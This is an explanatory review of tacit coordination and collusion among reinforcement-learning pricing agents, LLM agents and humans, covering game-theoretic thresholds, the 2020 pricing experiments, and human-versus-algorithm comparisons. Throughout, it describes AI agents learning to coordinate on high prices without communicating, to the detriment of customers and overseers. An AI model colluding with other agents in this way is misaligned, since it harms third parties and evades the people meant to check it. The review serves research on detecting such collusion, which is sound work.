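# Tacit coordination among learning agents and among humans, and what the difference means for oversight

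## What tacit coordination is and how it is measured

Tacit coordination happens when two or more players settle on matching or mutually beneficial actions without exchanging messages. In game theory, a player is any person, firm or computer program that makes a choice whose result depends on the choices of others. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city coordinate tacitly if they both walk to the main station. Two petrol stations facing each other across a road also coordinate tacitly if they both keep their prices high because each expects the other to match any cut.

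Tacit collusion is tacit coordination that benefits the players and harms a third party. The third party may be a customer or an overseer, meaning a person, institution or AI system whose job is to check and correct the players. Competition authorities in Germany, France and Britain have raised the possibility that pricing software could learn to collude without being told to, as Werner notes in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025).

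People who cannot talk to each other often fail to coordinate, and they fail more often in larger groups, when the players are unequal, and under uncertainty. Learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour in response to feedback, also fail under some of these conditions but not others. This pattern is hard to understand without separating two problems that are both called coordination.

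### Matching and temptation

In a matching game, the players want the same thing and only have to pick the same option. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers agree. Random picks would agree one time in a hundred, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to such options in 1960. An option that stands out to all players, and so lets them match without talking, is called a focal point, and the quality that makes it stand out is its salience. Once both players expect 50, neither gains by naming 51, so the only difficulty is forming the same expectation.

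In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Self-interested players who meet only once will defect. If they expect to play again, each can give the other a reason to cooperate by threatening to stop cooperating after a defection. The threat must be credible, meaning that carrying it out must be in the punisher's own interest once the other has defected. Two sellers face the same dilemma when both could charge a high price but each could take the whole market by undercutting the other.

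Many situations combine shared and conflicting interests. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* studies what Schelling called tacit bargaining, where two players both want to match but prefer different options. The best-known successes of focal points come from games in which the players rank the outcomes the same way, so those successes are weak evidence that focal points work when the rankings differ.

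### How patient the players must be

A threat can sustain cooperation only if the players care enough about later rounds. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Experimenters create the same incentive in the laboratory by continuing the game after each round with probability δ. A game lasts four rounds on average when δ is 0.75 and twenty when it is 0.95.

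Let C be a player's profit per round while everyone cooperates, D the profit in the single round in which that player deviates, and P the profit per round under punishment afterwards. Take the harshest threat, under which one deviation ends cooperation for good. Cooperating forever is worth C/(1 − δ). Deviating brings D once and then P in every later round, worth D + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives the patience threshold:

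δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

The numerator is what a player gains by cheating for one round. The denominator is that gain plus C − P, the loss from punishment in each later round. The larger this loss is relative to the gain, the less patience players need to sustain cooperation.

In Werner's experimental market, for example, sixty simulated buyers each want one unit, will pay up to 4 for it, and buy from the cheapest firm. Firms have no costs, set whole-number prices, and split the buyers evenly if they tie. The competitive price is 1. Two firms that both charge 4 earn 120 each. If one undercuts to 3, it sells to all sixty buyers and earns 180. If both then fall back to 1, each earns 30 per round. The threshold is (180 − 120)/(180 − 30) = 0.40. With three firms, the undercutter still earns 180, but a cooperating firm earns only 80 and a punished one 20, so the threshold rises to 100/160 = 0.625.

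These figures depend on the threatened punishment. If two firms punished by pricing at 0, where neither could gain by changing its price alone, the threshold would drop to about 0.33. Werner set δ at 0.95, far above all of these thresholds, so impatience doesn't explain any failure to collude in his market.

The harshest threat is one strategy among several, and three of them come up constantly in this literature. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, define them for the prisoner's dilemma:

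- **Grim trigger** starts by cooperating and defects forever once anyone has defected.
- **Tit-for-tat** starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round.
- **Win-stay lose-shift** starts by cooperating and then cooperates only if both players chose the same action in the previous round.

Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift look alike while both players cooperate, but they lead to different outcomes when one player defects by accident. If both players use grim trigger, they never cooperate again. If both use tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting on each other. If both use win-stay lose-shift, they both defect for one round, see that they made the same choice, and go back to cooperating. However, a player who always defects can exploit win-stay lose-shift every second round. And because its punishment lasts only one round, it deters cheating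 only among more patient players.

### Strategic uncertainty and the critical belief

When players pass the patience threshold, cooperation can last if both expect it. But a player about to move doesn't know what the other expects. This doubt about what other players will do is called strategic uncertainty, and it remains even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. If both defect, each gets 25. If both cooperate, each gets R, which the experimenters varied. The patience threshold, the lowest discount factor at which cooperation can be an equilibrium, is (50 − R)/25. This is 0.40 when R is 40 and 0.72 when R is 32, so a discount factor of 0.75 is above both.

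Now suppose a player considers only two plans, grim trigger and always defecting, and believes the partner follows one or the other. With R at 40 and δ at 0.75, the whole game is worth the following to that player:

| Own plan | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | 160 | 87 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 |

Grim trigger earns 35 more than always defecting against a cooperative partner, but 13 less against a defector, because it cooperates in the first round while the defector does not. If p is the probability that the partner is cooperative, grim trigger has the higher expected payoff when 35p exceeds 13(1 − p), or when p is above 13/48 (about 0.27). This threshold is called the critical belief. Economists also call it the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting.

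When R is lowered to 32, only the top-left entry changes, from 160 to 128. The gain from successful cooperation falls from 35 to 3, while the loss from misplaced trust stays at 13, so the critical belief rises to 13/16, about 0.81. A player who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect should cooperate in the first game and defect in the second, though cooperation is sustainable in both. Human players opened with cooperation 61% of the time in the first game and 26% in the second.

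The payoff of 12 for a betrayed cooperator affects the critical belief but not the patience threshold. If that payoff were 0 instead, with R at 40, the critical belief would rise from 0.27 to about 0.42, while the threshold would stay at 0.40. Cooperation can therefore become much riskier even though sustaining it requires no more patience.

The calculation allows for only one cooperative plan, and the result depends on which plan is used. Tit-for-tat gives the same numbers as grim trigger, because the two act alike towards each other and towards a constant defector. Win-stay lose-shift gives different numbers, because it keeps going back to cooperating with a defector. In the game with R at 40, using it instead of grim trigger gives a critical belief of about 0.91. The standard figure therefore measures how risky cooperation is for players who punish firmly, and it may understate the risk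 for players who punish in some other way.

### Why theory permits cooperation without predicting it

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the table above, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose grim trigger, and also for both to always defect. If everyone expects the others to play their part in an equilibrium, nobody has a reason to act otherwise. The concept doesn't explain how players come to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

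Patient players in a repeated game can face far more than two possible outcomes. The folk theorem establishes that nearly any pattern of payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that every player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves alone. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of the laboratory evidence, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note that economists have commonly assumed that players find the equilibrium that is best for them all. The evidence contradicts this assumption, since in data from fifteen papers only about half of experienced players opened with cooperation where an equilibrium supported it. Cooperation became common only where it was very robust to strategic uncertainty, that is, where the critical belief was low.

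Once players are patient enough, the obstacle to cooperation in a repeated dilemma is no longer temptation. They instead have to match on a plan for the whole relationship, and one of the plans is risky to try alone. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) reports what is probably the cleanest test of this. In a game where cooperation after the first round was below 1%, letting players exchange free-form messages before starting raised the rate to 80%. The payoffs were the same, but talking had changed what the players expected of each other. When the experimenters lowered the discount factor until cooperation was barely an equilibrium, the messages no longer led to successful cooperation. Talk can therefore settle which equilibrium to play, but it doesn't remove the need for enough patience.

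### Measuring a match and measuring collusion

The usual measure for matching games is the coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. It goes back to *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994). If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is the sum over all options of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1), divided by n(n − 1). Suppose ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. The sum is 30 + 6 + 0 = 36, and dividing by 90 gives 0.40. Random choice among three options would give about 0.33, so this group coordinated only slightly better than chance. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised version, 1.2 in this example, where 1 means no better than chance.

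The index counts matches from any cause, including similarity between the players. Two copies of a program that both favour the first item on a list will match repeatedly without either taking the other into account. Experimenters try to separate these causes by varying the instructions. Aharon and colleagues adopted a design from an earlier human study, with three versions of each question: pick an answer, guess what another participant would pick, or try to coordinate with that participant. A high score under "pick" points to similarity, and a rise under "coordinate" suggests that players are reasoning about each other.

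For markets, the usual index of collusion places the observed outcome on a scale from competition to the best the firms could do jointly:

(observed − competitive)/(joint maximum − competitive)

In Werner's market the scale runs from a price of 1 to a price of 4, so an average price of 2.5 scores 0.5. Calculating the score from profits gives the same result there, because all sixty buyers buy at any price up to 4. In markets where buyers drop out as prices rise, the price and profit scores differ, so it matters which one a researcher reports.

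A high score doesn't establish collusion. Firms may repeatedly raise prices in the hope that others will follow, which raises the average price even if no attempt succeeds. A badly trained program may charge 4 because it never learned that 3 would earn more. Werner therefore also checked whether his programs' learned strategies made a price cut unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, researchers mostly report the share of cooperative choices, and what that share measures depends on which rounds they count. Vespa and colleagues treat the first round as a measure of intentions and later rounds as a measure of success. If 60% of players open with cooperation, two players matched at random will both do so only 36% of the time.

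### Two kinds of learning agent

Most of the economic research on learning agents uses Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that remembers one round faces four situations (both cooperated, both defected, or one of each in either order) and has two actions, so it keeps a table of eight numbers. After every round it updates one of them:

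new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose R is 40, δ is 0.75 and α is 0.1, and the agent currently values "cooperate after mutual cooperation" at 120. It and its partner both cooperate, and it receives 40. The bracket comes to 40 + 0.75 × 120 = 130, so the estimate moves from 120 to 121. Endless mutual cooperation is worth 160, so the estimate needs many more updates to get close. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training proceeds.

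The programs learn slowly. Werner trained his against one another until the best action in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds, while Kasberger and colleagues required 100 million. The researchers then froze the strategies and measured them. Each participant in Werner's main human experiment played 53 rounds, so "learning" means something quite different for the programs and for people.

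An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions. Its weights are usually fixed before the game begins, and it adapts to the text in its context, which grows during play and can include the rules, the record of earlier rounds and anything others have written. A Q-learner starts with arbitrary numbers in its table, and "50" is to it one action label among a hundred. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so some options stand out to it from the first move. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) calls this default salience, meaning what stands out to a model from its prompt and weights before it has seen anyone else act. The paper distinguishes this from precedent, the salience an option gains because others visibly chose it before. Copies of one model share their default salience, but they can pick up precedent only if they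 can see what the others did.

### How silent the players really are

That condition makes "without communicating" a matter of degree. At one extreme, as in the number game, two players choose once, at the same moment, and learn nothing about each other beforehand, so no match can result from signals.

Repeated play with visible actions loosens the condition that players don't communicate, because their actions can serve as signals. A firm that raises its price to 4 while its rival stays at 1 loses all its sales for that round, and the rival can see both the higher price and the loss. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, modelled players who don't know whether their partner is patient or impatient, and who signal and coordinate through their actions alone. In their model, the longer two players have gone without cooperating,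 the less likely they are to start, so a lack of cooperation also conveys information. Economists still call this tacit, which is reasonable because the players exchange nothing except moves in the game. How much a move can convey depends on monitoring, which is what a player can observe of the others' past actions.

The line between tacit coordination and communication is less clear for LLM agents, because the record of a rival's moves reaches the model as text in its context, just as a message would. Tan and colleagues' experiment involves both. Copies of a model take a quiz and share a wiki with no search function and no list of pages, so one copy can read another's note only by guessing the exact title of the page. The copies settle on a title without communicating, which is tacit coordination in the strict sense, but the note on the page is a message.

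## How learning agents come to cooperate without talking

Even two patient players have to settle on a cooperative plan, and trying one alone is risky. A Q-learning agent starts with a table of numbers that its designer filled in, and has no plan or beliefs about the other player. Pairs of these agents still often end up charging high prices. Economists disagree about whether this happens because the agents learn to punish price cuts or because they never discover that cutting prices in the right way would be profitable.

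### A few rounds of Q-learning

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, analyse a market with only two prices, which is small enough to follow by hand. Each of two firms charges either a low price of 1.47, the competitive level, or a high price of 1.93, which maximises their joint profit. If both charge the high price, each earns 33.75 (profits are multiplied by 100), and if both charge the low price, each earns 22.29. If only one charges the low price, it earns 36.79 and the other earns 11.80, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma.

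Each agent remembers one round, so its table holds eight estimates, one for each of the two prices in each of four situations. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.15. Each estimate starts at the discounted total its price would earn if charged forever against a rival that picks at random, which is 455.5 for the high price and 590.8 for the low one.

In every round the agent observes the last pair of prices, chooses a new price, receives a profit and revises the matching estimate. Here are three rounds for one agent:

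| Round | Last prices (own, rival) | New prices (own, rival) | Profit | Revised estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | high, high | high, high | 33.75 | high price: 455.5 → 476.4 |
| 2 | high, high | low, high | 36.79 | low price: 590.8 → 591.9 |
| 3 | low, high | low, low | 22.29 | low price: 590.8 → 589.7 |

In round 1, the profit plus the discounted best estimate in the new situation is 33.75 + 0.95 × 590.8 = 595.0. The new estimate is therefore 0.85 × 455.5 + 0.15 × 595.0 = 476.4.

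All the estimates favour the low price at this stage, so the agent charged the high price in round 1 only because it was exploring, which means picking a price at random. The chance of exploring in round t is e^(−βt), where β is a small number the designer chooses. If β is 0.0001, the agent explores 37% of the time after 10,000 rounds and 2% of the time after 40,000.

For the agent to prefer the high price after a round of high prices, that estimate must exceed 590.8. Each round in which the rival also charges the high price moves it towards 595, and each round in which the rival undercuts moves it towards 573. If the other estimates don't change, the agent comes to prefer the high price only when the rival matches it about four times out of five. Even if the rival matches every time, this takes 22 rounds. A rival that still picks at random matches only half the time, so cooperation can't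 develop until the agents explore less. But the agents also need to try the high price together by chance, which happens less often as exploration declines.

This is why learning is slow. In simulations by den Boer and colleagues, mutual win-stay lose-shift became an equilibrium only at round 12,308, when the exploration rate had fallen to 29%. Hardly any pairs played it before then, but 41% eventually settled on it.

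### The 2020 pricing experiment

The two-price market simplifies the one in the best-known experiment on algorithmic collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had each of two firms' agents choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The agents saw both prices from the last round, so each agent faced 225 possible situations and had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. They exchanged no messages, and nobody instructed them to collude. A session normally ended once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

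The average profit gain, an index of collusion calculated from profits, ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. It was 85% in the combination studied most closely, and it fell but stayed well above zero with more firms, unequal costs or randomly varying demand.

Calvano and colleagues then froze the learned strategies, forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, and let both strategies continue. The other firm cut its own price in the next round. When the starting price was 1.78, for instance, it cut to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, typically costing the firm that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit. None of the agents learned grim trigger, a strategy of punishing forever,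 which would have left an agent stuck in a price war as soon as either side explored.

Two further results support the idea that the agents had learned a threat. Agents without memory, which can't punish, ended up close to competitive prices. Shortsighted agents give little weight to future punishment, and with a discount factor of 0.35 the profit gain fell to 16%. Also, after a small forced cut, both firms went below the cut price before coming back up. The researchers argue that a system returning mechanically to its resting point would be unlikely to do this.

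### High prices without a threat

Suppose an agent in the two-price market knows nothing about its rival and records only the average profit that each price has earned so far. If the rival has happened to match it every time, the high price averages 33.75 and the low price 22.29, so the high price looks better. Both averages are correct, but the agent has never undercut a high price, so it has no record of the 36.79 it would earn by doing so. The high price can also have the better average when matching is imperfect, provided the rival matches both prices equally often and does so more than 69% of the time.

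Computer scientists call an agent of this kind a bandit learner, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. It chooses among actions using only its own past choices and payoffs. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, worked out when two such learners end up preferring the high price in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the answer depends on how they explore:

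- If both use the same deterministic rule, they always collude. They start from the same empty record and make the same choice in every round, so neither ever sees what undercutting earns.
- If both keep exploring at random at a constant rate, they never collude in the long run. Their random choices are independent, so each keeps seeing what happens when the prices differ.
- If exploration fades over time, they sometimes collude, depending on what happened early on.

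When agents explore at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to one price, the chance of collusion is 25% after one round of exploration and falls exponentially as the exploration gets longer. Firms have a reason to avoid constant exploration, even though it seems like a simple remedy for collusion. In a market whose profits don't depend on a learning rival, an agent continues to lose money for as long as it picks prices at random.

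A related mechanism operates in Q-learning agents without memory. Banchio and Mantegazza call it spontaneous coupling in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). When both agents charge the low price, each agent's estimate of that price's value falls, because mutual low prices earn little. Once it falls below the estimate for the high price, the agent switches. If both switch at about the same time, they earn high profits and keep the high price for a while. Their estimates for the low price are now out of date and recover slowly, because the agents rarely try that price. Eventually one agent undercuts the other, both return to the low price, and the cycle starts again. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises the result as alternating phases of cooperation and defection. The coupling disappears if exploration exceeds a threshold that depends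 on the payoffs.

The coupling arises because an agent learns quickly about the price it is charging and slowly about other prices. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learning about all actions at the same rate prevents the coupling. It is less certain how well their theory predicts the amount of cooperation, because it approximates learning as a continuous process. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that the theory fits simulations less well when the learning and exploration rates differ from those in the original paper.

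Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested the remedy in pricing simulations. They compared agents that revise only the estimate for the price they charged with agents that revise the estimate for every price, using what each would have earned against the rival's actual price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which reviews the debate, reports that the second method brought prices down to the competitive level when agents considered only current profit. In the two-price market, the low price earns 36.79 against a high-priced rival, while the high price earns 33.75. Against a low-priced rival, the low price earns 22.29 and the high price 11.80. An agent that makes this comparison every round therefore can't keep a higher estimate for the high price.

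These results show that high prices can arise without any threat, but not that they arose that way in the 2020 experiment. Agents without memory priced almost competitively in that experiment, so memory clearly mattered. Whether the agents used it to deter price cuts is still disputed.

### Why a forced price cut doesn't settle the dispute

Strategies that don't deter undercutting can produce the same price pattern as punishment. den Boer and colleagues give an example with two prices. Firm B responds to an undercut by charging the low price for one round. Firm A never responds to an undercut, but after undercutting B it charges the low price for one more round. Both firms return to the high price after a round in which both charge the low one.

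If firm A is forced to undercut, both firms charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price. Over the two rounds A earns 36.79 + 0.95 × 22.29 = 58.0, when it could have earned 65.8 by leaving its price alone. But firm B could undercut without any response from A and earn 36.79 in every round instead of 33.75, so this is not an equilibrium, even though the response to A looks like successful deterrence. In the two-price simulations, 57% of pairs did not end up in a collusive equilibrium, yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time. A good part of the high pricing was therefore not sustained by a stable threat.

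With 15 prices there are far too many possible strategies to list, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the market of the 2020 experiment, froze their strategies and tested them. After a price cut, the agents showed the same pattern as in the original experiment. The researchers then forced one firm to raise its price to the joint-profit maximum, which benefits the other firm. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other firm cut its price just as it had after an undercut. This is odd behaviour for a cartel, but it doesn't refute the punishment explanation, because a strategy can in principle punish any departure from the usual price.

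The return to high prices is even weaker evidence. Once the researchers freeze two agents' strategies, each pair of prices leads to only one next pair, and with 225 possible pairs the sequence must eventually repeat. In 89% of the pairs of trained agents, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so prices would have come back after any disturbance. Even pairs of agents with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, although the random pairs took nearly three times as long.

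The agents also did badly against an opponent that actually punished. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each agent with a scripted grim trigger player that started at the cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents had undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. The researchers could write working punishment strategies into the agents' table format by hand, so the format didn't cause the failure.

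### The test that separates the two explanations

The two explanations differ on whether a firm could earn more by changing its plan while its partner's strategy stays frozen. If a threat keeps prices high, no other plan earns more than staying at the high price, but if prices are high because the firms haven't tried the alternatives, some other plan does. A researcher can calculate the best plan exactly, because against a frozen partner the firm faces an ordinary optimisation problem with 225 situations.

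Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether each agent could do better against its partner by changing its strategy. Cutting the price once and then returning to the old strategy was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original experiment. But the best plan, which accounts for the partner's reactions and can keep deviating, beat the learned strategy by 17.5% on average. Both agents were playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

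This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, where about half the sessions in the most closely studied setting ended with both agents playing best responses at the prices they charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 2020 calculation considered only one price change at a time. But Calvano and colleagues describe a comparison with the best response to the rival's whole strategy, so that may not explain the discrepancy. Differences in training probably explain part of it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs of agents under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to settle the question.

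Current evidence suggests that Q-learning agents learn reactions that make a simple price cut unprofitable, but these reactions would seldom deter a rival that can work out its best reply. Customers pay the high price whether or not the reactions would deter such a rival, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to stop the collusion. If the reactions are too weak to deter such a rival, a firm could break up the collusion by retraining one agent to exploit the other. If they are strong enough, retraining would not work.

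### Faster learners

Q-learning is slow partly because it updates only one number each round. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, so one experience also changes the estimates for similar prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a method called soft actor-critic in the same market. One network estimates how profitable each price is, and another chooses prices from a continuous range instead of a list. The agents could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, while Q-learning takes close to a million. At one price change per hour, that is about six years instead of about a century.

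The faster learning came with weaker collusion. Over 100 runs, the average profit gain was about 30%, whereas picking prices at random from the same range would have yielded at least 40%. In 36% of the cases Frick tested, a one-round price cut was unprofitable. This does not necessarily show that threats deterred cuts, because the figure was 41% early in training, when prices were still near the competitive level and a cut was unprofitable without any threat. When a cut was profitable, the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent. Frick also tested only single cuts, not the best possible plan for deviating.

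Frick reports that a different method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds. It belongs to a family of methods that developers use to fine-tune large language models. It reached high prices faster than the other methods, and did so without any punishment. Its agents charged high prices whatever the rival did, which leaves them open to any competitor that undercuts.

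Some market rules make tacit coordination hard for learning agents. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, modelled public procurement, where the lowest bid wins. In their model a firm that bids high earns nothing if even one competitor bids low. They trained several kinds of reinforcement-learning agents, which mostly failed to coordinate on high bids.

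### Three tests in an electricity market

Electricity markets have few sellers, and they compete repeatedly. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generating companies on a small grid. Each company's agent saw its own output and profit and the resulting prices across the grid, but not the other companies' bids. The researchers trained the agents with deep reinforcement learning for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of the market. During training, the networks that scored each agent's choices could use information about the whole market, so the agents didn't learn in complete isolation.

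High prices alone can't show collusion here, because a generator behind a congested power line can charge more without anyone's cooperation. The researchers therefore set three criteria:

- **Punishment of deviation.** When one company switches to the bid that maximises its immediate profit, the others should lower their bids, reduce its profit and later return to their old bids.
- **Dependence on foresight.** Agents retrained with little memory and a very low discount factor should behave more competitively.
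- **Short-term profitability of deviations.** When the companies take turns switching to their best immediate reply, the first to deviate should gain at first and later earn less than before.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied the criteria to the three versions that looked most suspicious. Two of them, both with low demand, met the first and third criteria. The result on the second criterion was mixed. Shortsighted agents with little memory bid about as high as before, but they no longer punished deviations. The researchers count this as support for collusion, since the punishment depended on memory and foresight. But the high bids didn't depend on the punishment, and the researchers accept that congestion on the grid explains part of them. The third version, with medium demand, met none of the criteria, and they attributed its high prices to market power.

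The third criterion is close to the best-plan test, but it assumes that the other companies will also start looking for their best immediate replies, which leads to a price war. It therefore doesn't measure what a company could earn if the others kept to the strategies they had learned. The punishment in the two low-demand markets is real, but it is still unknown whether it would deter a company that planned ahead.

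### What the designer sets and what the agents learn

The designer, not the learning process, determines how patient these agents are, usually by writing a discount factor into the update rule. Frick's agents maximise average profit, which gives later rounds the same weight as the present one. The designer also decides how many past rounds the agent can use, how fast exploration fades, which estimates the agent updates each round and how long training lasts.

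The choice of available prices also affects the results, though less obviously. In the 2020 experiment, most of the available prices were above the competitive price, so the firms made good profits even while picking at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that with a list centred on the competitive price, random picking would have left profits 22% below the competitive level. The number of prices matters too. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 without changing the amount of training, the index of collusion fell from 0.64 to 0.23, because the agents had many more situations to explore in the same time.

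The agents learn how high to price and how to react to each other, and what they learn varies a great deal between identical pairs. In the main setting of the 2020 experiment, only 28% of sessions ended with both firms charging the same constant price. In the others, the two firms charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle.

At a discount factor of 0.95, as den Boer and colleagues point out, everything a firm earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to the total value of its profits. A firm with this discount factor could therefore sustain collusion once the agents had learned it, but would gain far too little to make hundreds of thousands of rounds of learning worthwhile. Firms could avoid the wait by training their agents in simulation, where a session takes a few seconds of computing time, but the agents would then meet partners they hadn't trained with. When Calvano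 and colleagues rematched trained agents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. As the agents kept learning, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

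## Humans and learning agents in the same game

People in the same market might also have achieved a profit gain of 85%, so that figure alone doesn't show that learning agents coordinate better than people. Testing this directly requires putting both in the same environment. The two most careful studies of this kind, which share an author, seem to contradict each other. In Werner's pricing game with two firms, algorithms colluded almost perfectly and humans did not. In the prisoner's dilemmas of Kasberger and colleagues, humans cooperated more than algorithms in all twelve settings.

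### A pricing game with two or three firms

Werner recruited 313 people to play several versions of the market with sixty simulated buyers, where 1 is the competitive price and 4 the most profitable one. In the all-human versions, each person played three supergames, which are complete repeated games against the same rivals. These lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds. Participants saw every firm's price after each round, could not send messages, and never met the same rival in two supergames. For comparison, Werner ran 1,000 simulations of Q-learning agents for each market size and measured the prices after training.

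| Average market price | Humans, 1st supergame | Humans, 2nd | Humans, 3rd | Algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two firms | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three firms | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two firms, the algorithms' prices stayed well above the humans', even in extra sessions where people played six supergames. With three firms, the algorithms charged more than inexperienced humans, but by the third supergame the two groups' prices were statistically indistinguishable. Going from two firms to three lowered the price by 0.44 among experienced humans and by 1.72 among algorithms.

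The learned strategies help explain this. In 81.4% of the two-firm simulations and 62.7% of the three-firm ones, the algorithms learned strategies that made price cuts unprofitable. The 100 best-performing two-firm agents all learned the same version of win-stay lose-shift. They charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise they charged 1.

The strategy punishes a price cut for one round, which is enough to deter cuts with two firms but not with three. With two firms, a firm that cuts its price to 3 earns 180 and then 30 in the punishment round, for a total of 210, but it would earn 240 by charging 4 in both rounds. With three firms, the cut earns 180 and then 20, for a total of 200, compared with 160 from charging 4 in both rounds. The cut is therefore more profitable however patient the firm is, and collusion at 4 needs a longer punishment.

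Some three-firm agents learned longer punishments, including 53 of the 100 best-performing ones. But about four-fifths of these strategies occurred only once, each with its own sequence of prices after a deviation. They were tailored to the rivals the agent had trained with and would probably work poorly against other rivals.

Werner also chose the algorithms' settings as a firm would, looking for high profits and resistance to exploitation, so the average of 2.26 is for well-tuned algorithms. Across all the learning rates and exploration schedules in the study, 53% of the three-firm strategies charged the competitive price.

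### Twelve prisoner's dilemmas

Kasberger and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. They combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (R) with four discount factors (δ), which gave twelve settings. They took human data for eight settings from earlier experiments and ran their own experiments with 240 participants for the other four. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents in each setting.

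The table below gives the percentage of cooperative choices. The first number in each cell is for humans, the second for algorithms with the standard amount of exploration, and the third for algorithms that explored much more.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 21 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 0.35 / 0 | 68 / 31 / 27 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 / 0 | 80 / 39 / 20 | 89 / 66 / 81 |
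| 0.95 | 52 / 38 / 8 | 83 / 55 / 85 | 88 / 60 / 91 |

Humans cooperated more than the standard algorithms in all twelve settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In the other four, the algorithms varied widely from pair to pair, and the human data came from only six to eight independent groups per setting. The human averages also include the rounds in which people were still learning, while the algorithms' averages cover only play after training, which favours the algorithms.

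The widest gap is at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where humans cooperated about 60% of the time and algorithms 0.35%. Kasberger and colleagues conclude that humans cooperate more than algorithms mainly where cooperation is risky or can't be sustained. That describes much of the table, but in this setting cooperation is an equilibrium and, by the usual measure, not very risky (the critical belief is 0.27).

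For win-stay lose-shift, however, the critical belief is 0.91, because always defecting against it earns 157, almost as much as the 160 from cooperating. People who cooperate mostly use grim trigger and tit-for-tat, while these algorithms often use win-stay lose-shift, so the same game may be much riskier for the algorithms than for people. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the size of the gap.

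More exploration made the algorithms' results more extreme. Through random exploration alone, the standard version tries each action in each situation about 20 times on average, and the high-exploration version about 1,000 times. With δ at 0.95 and R at 40 or 48, the high-exploration algorithms cooperated more than humans, by 2 and 4 percentage points. With a memory of two or three rounds, their lead grew to between 8 and 14 points. In most other settings, exploring more reduced cooperation or left it at zero.

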